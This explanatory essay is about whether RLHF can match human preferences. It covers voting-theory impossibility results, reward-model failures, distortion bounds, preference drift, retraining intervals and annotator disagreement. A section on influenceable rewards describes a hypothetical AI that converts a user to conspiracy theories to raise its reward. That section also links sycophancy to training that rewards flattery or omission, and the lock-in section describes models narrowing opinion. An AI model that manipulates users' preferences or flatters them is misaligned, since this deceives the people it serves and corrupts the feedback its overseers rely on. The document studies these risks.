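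However, each majority here is a single person's judgment. Suppose one randomly chosen person judges each pair in the 60–40 case. A comes first 36% of the time and B 40%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. The reward model follows the labels each time, but the labels often differ from what most people want. A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats thousands of similar prompts alike, the individual labels add up to 60–40 splits again, and B comes first.

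Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. If everyone ranks every option, this method, called "Copeland RLHF", respects unanimity, puts a majority's favourite first and selects any Condorcet winner. In the 60–40 case it would choose A. But it counts a 51–49 split as much as a 99–1 split, which discards the little information that comparisons can give about how strongly people feel.

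### Breaking even unanimous preferences

The Borda and Copeland results assume that a reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best. Real reward models score answers by their features, so changing one answer's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It proves that fitting such a reward with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or any of a broad class of similar penalties, can violate unanimity, meaning that the model can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Even when the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a consistent ranking, the model can rank the answers differently. Both failures can happen even when every annotator ranks all the answers.

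In the proof, two groups disagree about almost everything but agree that one answer is better than a near-copy of it. Because the two answers have nearly the same features, ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the penalty, while disputed comparisons between very different answers add much more. Training therefore produces weights that reduce the penalty from the disputed comparisons but reverse the one preference both groups share.

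Ge and colleagues found that training on majority votes restores consistency with majorities in the linear case but can still overrule a unanimous preference. They designed a rule, based on Copeland's voting method, that respects both. The rule fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. They present the rule as theory and don't claim it would produce a better chatbot.

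Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making reward models more flexible isn't enough to guarantee unanimity. They treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, so a reward model violates unanimity when it scores an answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They prove that this can still happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their weights. The polynomial rewards can also contradict majorities.

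These theorems show that bad datasets exist for each size of model, but not how often developers would run into one. Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of annotators, as Hollender and Kraiczy note, so the problem is more pressing when the voters are a few written principles. They also show that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing which answers to compare, though the reward could still contradict majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead relaxes the linear model and examines the drawbacks of imposing the conditions anyway.

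### How much average welfare RLHF can lose

A developer might not mind breaking a condition if people still got good answers on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could have achieved to the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

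In their setup, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula using their own utilities multiplied by a number $s$, which sets how reliably they pick the answer they like better. If each person supplies one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

When $s$ is 5, someone with the most to gain from an answer chooses it 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. This is because someone with half as much to gain chooses the answer 92% of the time, which makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a moderate one in the data.

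RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the model can move any distance from its starting version, RLHF's distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and at most some multiple of $s^2$. If that distance is limited, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $s$, and it can be unbounded if the developer picks the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way.

These are worst cases, and a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more reassuring. It examines the mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the model gives before RLHF. When the two match, an RLHF-trained model can serve people almost as well on average as the best possible model. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers already prefer to use comparisons of their current model's own answers for practical reasons,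 so they may be avoiding the worst cases unintentionally.

### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If developers also knew how strongly people felt, measured on a common scale, they could add up those strengths. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to turn alignment into a fairly simple optimisation problem. Developers can add limits on the harm to any person or group. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

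Weighing preferences by strength requires comparing that strength between people. There is no agreed way to tell whether one person dislikes a blunt reply more than another dislikes a warm one, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get. Asking people how strongly they feel would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Another way to avoid cycles is to assume that people disagree only in certain ways. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, covers the standard example, single-peaked preferences. Suppose replies range from very warm to very blunt, and each person has an ideal point and likes replies less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority preferences then never form a cycle, and the middle person's favorite reply beats every other in a majority vote. But people may also disagree about length or honesty, and when several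 such qualities matter, cycles can return.

Even when the restriction holds, standard training may not lead to the majority's answer. In the 60–40 case, the rankings are single-peaked if the answers are ordered A, B, C. The person in the middle prefers A, but the reward model still ranks B first.

A developer could also remove cycles by using a reward model too coarse to tell some answers apart. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse model ignores differences people care about, while a detailed one exposes more cycles that no score can fit. In their tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error from these two sources was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

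The remaining option is to give up on a group ranking and let the model choose among answers at random, with suitable probabilities. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, does this. It estimates how many people would prefer one answer to another, rather than giving each answer a single score, and then has two models compete to give the preferred answer. In theory, the contest ends at a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Voting theorists call this a *maximal lottery*. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the model would give each reply a third of the time.

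Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about $s/2$ for large $s$, however the developer samples the comparisons. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, since it always produces the same answer only if there is a Condorcet winner. But when there is one, the model always gives that answer. In the 60–40 case, it would be A, which 40% of people like least.

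Minorities do better under random dictatorship, where the model follows the wishes of one randomly chosen person each time. This rule passes Arrow's test only in the sense that nobody is always the dictator, but nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effects. But random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is everyone's second choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops rules for representing groups in proportion to their size, and these match a consistent set of majorities only in a limiting case.

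| Rule | 60–40 case | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard RLHF on pooled data) | B | three-way tie | Adding or removing a losing answer can change the winner |
| Copeland (training on majority votes) | A | three-way tie | Narrow and overwhelming majorities count the same |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | A | each reply a third of the time | No protection for a minority when one answer beats all others |
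| Random dictatorship | A 60%, B 40% | each reply a third of the time | No compromises |
| Highest average utility | depends on strength of feeling | depends on strength of feeling | Somebody must compare feelings between people |

Random answers are acceptable when the question is how much sympathy to show, but they are harder to defend when it is what limits to place on a model's behaviour. For example, if majorities preferred policy A on tailored political messages to B, B to C, and C to A, a model that picked one of the three at random each time would suit hardly anyone, and users could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

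### What impossibility shows

No rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but a society can still settle on a rule. Countries elect governments by rules that break at least one condition, usually independence, and losing voters mostly accept the results. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares eight ways of combining preferences in training, all of which break independence. It also provides smooth approximations of two classical rules, Copeland and Kemeny. Kemeny picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Developers can train with these approximations in the ordinary way, though tests so far have used only synthetic data. A related review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), warns that conditions written into training as penalties may fail without anyone noticing.

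The theorem therefore shows that people's preferences don't determine the target by themselves, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that there is no target at all. In the 60–40 case, B wins under one reasonable rule and A under another, and neither result misstates what anybody wants. Once people have agreed on a rule and a way to break ties, a model has a definite target to match. At present, developers often make this choice by default, because fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons means using something close to Borda.

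*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and RLHF affect how the classical results apply. Ge and colleagues stress that voters rank all the candidates, while annotators see only a small sample of what a model might write, so the reward model has to predict their preferences about the rest. Agreeing on a voting rule wouldn't settle how to make those predictions.

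How much the choice of rule matters in practice depends on how often the rules disagree about real requests. Researchers can't derive this from theorems, but they could measure it with complete rankings from many people. OpenAI's survey collected this kind of data by having about 1,000 people rank four answers to contested requests. If Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries nearly always chose the same answer, social choice theory would give much less support to the view that disagreement makes alignment unfinishable. If the rules often split on political or sexual content, where the survey found most of the conflict, it would be hard to keep treating the training penalty as a technical detail.

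The other test is whether people accept the result when the rule goes against them. A company could announce its rule for combining preferences in advance, publish the cases where a different rule would have given another answer, and see how the people who lost respond. If they accepted the outcomes, as voters usually do, that would be good evidence that this part of the work can be finished. If they demanded a new rule after each loss, or if organised groups began ranking answers strategically, that would be evidence against it.

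## Do preferences stay still long enough to be matched?

A rule for combining preferences gives a model a target based only on what people wanted when they were asked. If the same people answer differently next week, either their preferences have changed or some of their answers were noise. To follow a real change, developers should rely on the newest answers, but to average out noise, they should keep the old answers and collect more.

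### Asking the same people again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave the same people the same moral choices several times over up to two weeks. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions, on average about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons and lasting about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results describe only them.

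For each repeated comparison between two patients, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person chose the patient they picked less often overall. On average this happened 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 34–38% over six to ten answers, rather than 50%, because one patient would usually come out ahead by luck. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway to what chance alone would produce.

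*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier studies by some of the same researchers, with only 19 and 52 participants but up to ten sessions each. In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on three comparisons that divided the participants, and 1% of the time or less on three where about 99% of all answers agreed. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six. Preferences were therefore least steady where people disagreed with one another, which is where a developer most needs to know what they want.

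Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the smaller studies, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one comparison. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Part of the disagreement comes from the models themselves, since session models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 88% of the time. The gap between 80% and 74% also probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models used to compare different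 people learned from all of each person's sessions instead of just one, so they should contain less error and therefore agree more often.

### Noise or a change of mind

A person whose preferences never change can still give different answers to the same question, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If someone's scores for two patients differ by 1.4, the formula predicts that they will choose the lower-scoring patient about 20% of the time. If the scores differ by 2.75, it predicts about 6%. So the rates in the kidney studies are not, by themselves, evidence of drift.

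If preferences drift, answers given further apart in time should also differ more. Keswani and colleagues tested this by fitting a model to each person's choices in each session and measuring how much the models agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then divided participants by how steady their answers and fitted models were. The 147 people whose answers and models were both steady began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Another 49 gave steady answers although their models shifted, and they simplified in the same way. A group of 55 changed their answers often but kept weighing many features in much the same way. The remaining 153, whose answers and models were both unsteady, used the most features and kept changing the weight they gave to each.

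Each of these patterns has more than one explanation. A person who considers five features in the first session and two in the last may have worked out what matters, or may be tired and taking a shortcut. The developer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the recorded choices could be identical. If people partly construct their preferences while answering, as some researchers argue, the later choices might be the first to reflect well-formed preferences. Keswani and colleagues call this ambiguity a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

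*DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, illustrates how knowing people's reasons can help. Eighteen annotators revisited four of their own earlier requests and chose again which actions the agent should take. Their new choices predicted their old ones about as well as GPT-5 did from their history, with scores of 0.67 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One annotator had first wanted a report to begin by defining fall detection, because this suited the intended audience. The second time, the annotator imagined being the reader and dropped the definitions, explaining that they "already know what a fall is". The annotator wanted different things for different readers, which is neither noise nor a change in values. The agent could have found this out by asking who the report was for.

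The reasons people give for their choices can also be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues asked the people who completed all five sessions what had influenced their choices, and those with the steadiest answers tended to name more features than their choices depended on.

People can also change how demanding they are without changing what they like. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn to play simple games for five or ten minutes at a time. In the two longer games, the same person gave similar behaviour very different ratings. Ji and Chen think this is because people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to succeed. They therefore compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has had little time to change.

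The same problem affects judgments of chatbots over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that when users say an AI system has become worse, either the system or their own standard may have changed, and that evidence about their standards is scarce. Comparing two answers side by side gives some protection, because an annotator who becomes stricter and marks both down by the same amount should still choose the same one. Ratings of single answers, collected months apart, lack this protection.

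### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues also measured how well models could predict people's choices. Personal models, each trained on one person's answers, erred 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but it predicted less accurately than the personal models for every group.

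Noise and change would both produce high error. A more telling test was to train a model on one session and track its error through the later ones. With pure noise, the error should be high but flat. In the least steady group, it grew with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. This is the study's best evidence that something about these people's decisions was changing, although growing fatigue could produce the same result.

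The participants were lay people making imaginary decisions, and the preferences of doctors or patients might be steadier. Most participants dropped out before the third session, and those who stayed may not be typical.

Individuals can change their preferences without changing the population's totals, as when 15 people in 100 switch from patient A to patient B and another 15 switch from B to A. Neither study measured whether the totals moved. Individual changes matter more for an assistant that adapts to one person than for a company training one model for everybody. But in one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, participants chose patient A only 53% of the time and departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, so it wouldn't take many one-sided changes to reverse the overall result.

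### Change over years

Two weeks is too short to show a shift in public opinion, but polls that repeat a question for decades can show one. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 70% did in 2021. A model that matched the majority view on this question in 1996 would have matched the minority view in 2021.

That is one of the faster changes in modern polling, yet it averages only about 1.7 percentage points a year. A company that retrains several times a year could easily keep up, and a model six months out of date would typically be less than one point behind. A population's views can also change without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them, but this happens even more slowly.

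Polls like this measure broad social attitudes, so they are only a rough guide to what people want from an AI system. As people find out what a new technology can do, they may revise their wishes about it much faster than their views on marriage. A sudden event can also move opinion in days, and an average over 25 years doesn't measure how quickly a developer would notice.

### Giving recent choices more weight

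Ordinary preference training treats a choice from two years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change this by multiplying each choice's penalty in direct preference optimisation (DPO) by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t$ is when the person made the choice, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a choice 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much, and one 50 steps older counts about 8% as much. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

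Son and colleagues tested the weighted version of DPO on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using data spread over 100 artificial time steps. In one test, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, and the weighted version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the current ones. In another test, the answers to survey questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Weighted training was over 60% accurate, against about 55% for ordinary training. Without drift, the two did equally well. Telling the model the date of each choice didn't help much.

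In all these tests the researchers created the drift themselves, so they knew that newer labels were better. When answers vary only because of noise, discounting the old ones discards useful data. Suppose annotators consistently split 73–27 between two replies, and a developer records one choice per step. An estimate from 1,000 equally weighted choices would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the weighted estimate would be off by about 7 points, because older choices would count for very little.

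The loss is much smaller when there are many choices at each step. With 100 per step, the typical error in the same example falls to 0.7 points. A company can get that much data from a population but rarely from one person. Weighting recent choices should therefore work better for following public opinion than an individual's preferences, although the kidney studies found instability in individuals.

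Son and colleagues split the model's error into a learning error from having too little data and a tracking error from data that no longer applies. They prove a bound on the total error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of choices, if the total amount of drift is fixed. Bounds for methods that assume fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with 4 times without it.

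A system can also adapt online, updating after every interaction instead of waiting for the next round of training. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes one that summarises product reviews. It keeps a weight for each theme a shopper might care about, such as durability or value for money, and uses the weights to pick sentences from the reviews. The themes a summary emphasised gain weight if the shopper rates it above their usual level and lose weight if they rate it below. Each update takes little computation because the language model that writes the final text never changes.

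Roy and colleagues tested this adaptation mainly with simulated feedback. In a separate study, people preferred summaries written for a particular shopping scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. That result supports personalisation, but it doesn't show that the system can keep up with a real person whose interests change. A system that adapts quickly will also adapt to ratings given carelessly or in a bad mood.

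### How close tracking can get

Better methods can reduce the tracking error, but only up to a limit. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) studies a decision-maker who must repeatedly choose an option while the losses from the options change. The decision-maker's *regret* is their total extra loss compared with someone who always knows the current best option. The paper caps the total change in losses over $T$ periods at $V_T$.

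Under fairly general conditions, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

$$V_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average extra loss per period proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$. If preferences change a few times and then settle, $V_T/T$ shrinks towards zero and so does the average loss. But if they keep changing at the same rate, $V_T/T$ stays constant and so does the average loss. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Because of the cube root, the rate of change would have to fall to an eighth of its original value to halve the average loss.

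*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound of the same form for a case closer to preference learning, in which an option's value depends on several drifting weights. Having eight times as many weights makes the bound four times as large.

A small example shows why the error is permanent. Suppose the right amount of sympathy in a reply goes up or down by one point each month, with equal chance, and a developer learns the exact level at the end of every month. The developer's best guess for the coming month is last month's level, which will always be one point off. Better measurement doesn't help, because the error comes from a change that hasn't happened yet. The developer could do better only if the changes were predictable, which the bounds don't rule out because they describe the worst case.

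Besbes and colleagues' own method starts learning afresh at fixed intervals and discards most of what it learned before. Long intervals give it more data to learn from, but the data becomes out of date. Companies face a similar choice about how often to retrain. Suppose a model's error grows by $d$ points a month after training, and each retraining costs $c$. To compare the two, $c$ has to be in the same units, so a $c$ of 2 means that retraining is as costly as being two points off for a month. A company that retrains every $\tau$ months then has an average loss per month of

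$$L(\tau) = \frac{d\,\tau}{2} + \frac{c}{\tau}$$

The first term is the average error between retrainings, and the second is the cost of retraining spread over the interval. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$\tau^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}, \qquad L(\tau^{*}) = \sqrt{2cd}$$

With $d = 1$ and $c = 2$, the best interval is two months and the average loss is two points, one from error and one from the cost of retraining. Retraining every month or every four months would raise the loss to 2.5 points. If retraining cost a quarter as much, the best interval would be one month and the average loss would fall to one point. The loss would reach zero only if preferences stopped changing or retraining cost nothing.

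If preferences drift steadily, a model therefore can't be matched to them once and for all, but it can still track them successfully. At the pace of the same-sex marriage polls, $d$ would be about 0.14 points a month. With $c$ still at 2, the best interval would be a little over five months and the average loss about 0.76 points. Most people would probably call a model that close to public opinion aligned with it.

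### When the model changes what people want

The calculations so far assume that preferences change on their own, but an assistant that people consult every day may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each further one at +100. Over three steps, the system gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than it would get by leaving him alone. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps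 ahead.

The original Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he had already been converted, while the converted Bob would want it always to do this. No behaviour is best by both standards, so a developer has to decide which Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find a flaw in each. Four of these methods show the range of problems.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Drawback |
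|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | Later satisfaction can outweigh his first objection |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead | His first objection doesn't count at all |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one | He can't change his mind |
| Every possible Bob's, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Nothing | Often rules out any useful help |

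Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most resembles the second row, because annotators judge an answer after it has already affected them. Training can then reward an answer for winning the annotator over by flattery, a confident tone or leaving something out. They suggest sycophancy can be understood this way.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans prevents some kinds of influence but can encourage others. It prevents the system from converting Bob, because the benefit of doing so comes only later. But clickbait gets an immediate click and only later reduces users' trust in the site, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

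These cases are invented, and they don't show how often real assistants change anyone's preferences. They also don't show that such influence is bad, since, as Carroll and colleagues note, the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence is welcome. For instance, a child may hate the first months of piano lessons and later be very glad of them. A developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob's case is more like piano lessons or indoctrination.

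The example shows that retraining, the remedy for ordinary drift, may fail here. If a company asks Bob what he wants after his conversion, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a model trained on his answer will supply them. The company's measurements would look excellent because the model's behaviour would closely match Bob's preferences. A small tracking error can therefore occur either because the model has learned what people want or because it has changed what they want.

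To separate the two, a company would need to know how Bob's preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence also compares people's preferences with what they would have been without the system. Researchers could estimate the difference by giving an assistant to some people and not others, then following both groups. This becomes harder as AI spreads, because even people who never use it read text that it wrote and talk to people who do.

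Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable assistance is possible. People help friends whose wishes change, and influence those wishes in the process, without a general theory of which wishes should count.

### A loop between models and their users

Models' influence on individuals could add up across a society. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn people's opinions, repeat them to millions of users, and learn them again from users who have become more confident in them. They think this loop could reduce the variety of opinion until one set of beliefs dominates and becomes very hard to dislodge.

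One mathematical model has a single AI and many users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user makes independent observations and also consults the AI, which learns from all the users. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the process repeats.

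The result depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With $N-1$ users, the group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which an opinion grows or shrinks each time it goes from the users to the AI and back. At 0.9, repeated opinions fade, and new observations eventually correct early mistakes. At 1.1, repeated opinions grow until they outweigh everything observed later, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

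Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that lock-in is almost inevitable for a product with millions of users, because people usually give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. The model also leaves out fact-checking and what an AI learns from sources other than people. Personalisation would replace one large loop with many small ones. By the same formula, a loop with a single user runs away only if $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1, so at least one side must give the other's opinions more weight than its own. Some users may trust an assistant that much, and a personalised assistant is designed to give its user's opinions a lot of weight.

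The theorem concerns facts, which people can get wrong. Preferences about tone or politics may have no right answer, so the main danger there is that people lose alternatives they might otherwise have considered.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, which had no knowledge beyond the group's opinions. The group began in two camps on the legacy of the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but held almost the same view after 200 rounds. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. But it is weak evidence about people, since language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, and the simulated people had nobody else to consult.

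The most relevant evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, perhaps because users were finding more uses for the models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new release can also attract different users or make some tasks more popular, and either could narrow what people write about without changing what they value.

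If lock-in did happen, most measurements developers rely on would improve. People would disagree less and change their answers less often, reward models would predict their choices more accurately, and companies could wait longer before retraining.

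## Can preferences be measured well enough to aim at?

All of these measurements start with annotators' choices between answers. Those choices depend partly on what people want, but also on haste, unclear instructions and how the developer worded the question.

### What a label records

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, and they gave a reason in a sentence or two. A developer can't tell from a label of "slightly better" whether the annotator checked the answer's facts or found the two impossible to rank and picked one anyway.

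Training usually discards the strength of a preference, even when annotators have marked an answer as only "slightly" better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded labels estimate probabilities more accurately and make less confident predictions when a preference is slight. Developers can therefore recover some of the missing information with little effort, provided that annotators use the scale in the same way. The annotators for HelpSteer3 may not have done so. Those from Scale AI mostly reported clear preferences, while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual answers, reported many near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies train annotators differently, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

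Developers may not notice if they measure preferences poorly. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, they usually judge a reward model by whether it helps produce a better chatbot, and seldom by how accurately it represents people's preferences.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement among people judging model outputs was modest from the start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

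People often disagree about which of two answers is better, though they agree more than the 50% of the time that guessing would produce. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and hired annotators did so 72% of the time. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 73% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data and 77% among a separate group. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, whom Anthropic had selected for the quality of their conversations rather than for their agreement.

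More expertise and more time haven't clearly raised these agreement rates. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, such as reports and slide decks. They had 14 years of experience on average and took over an hour per comparison, but agreed only 71% of the time.

Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement for HelpSteer3, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. But they first kept only the three closest labels for each pair of answers, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, partly because such questions seemed "overly subjective". If five annotators gave −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, only the negative labels would be kept. The dataset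 would then show a clear preference for the first answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the second. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with all the labels kept.

### Error, unclear tasks and taste

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience. Developers can fix the first kind, and the paper argues that they should record and study the second.

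Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in pairs where annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers examined a sample from each and noted the reasons, sometimes several for one pair. The most common were:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
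| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pots as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other acts the part | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | A false statement that some annotators miss or think unimportant | 14% | 24% |
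| Style of refusal | One model declines politely and the other corrects the user | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. Classifying the causes took judgement, though, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. There is also random error, since annotators contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator in one dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar questions they rated.

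Clearer tasks remove some disagreement between annotators. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave one overall judgement agreed 62% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Some annotators had probably been weighing the two qualities differently. With separate questions, annotators no longer have to weigh them, but the developer must then decide how much each one counts.

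### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict labels. Suppose each comparison has a true answer, and each annotator independently reports it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree a share $a$ of the time,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = a, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

When agreement $a$ is 0.7, $p$ is about 0.82, so even a reward model that always gave the true answer would match a single annotator's label only 82% of the time. At Anthropic's 63% agreement, it would match about 75% of the time. The reward models in Lambert and colleagues' 2023 paper matched people's choices 60–75% of the time, so a good part of their apparent error may have come from the labels.

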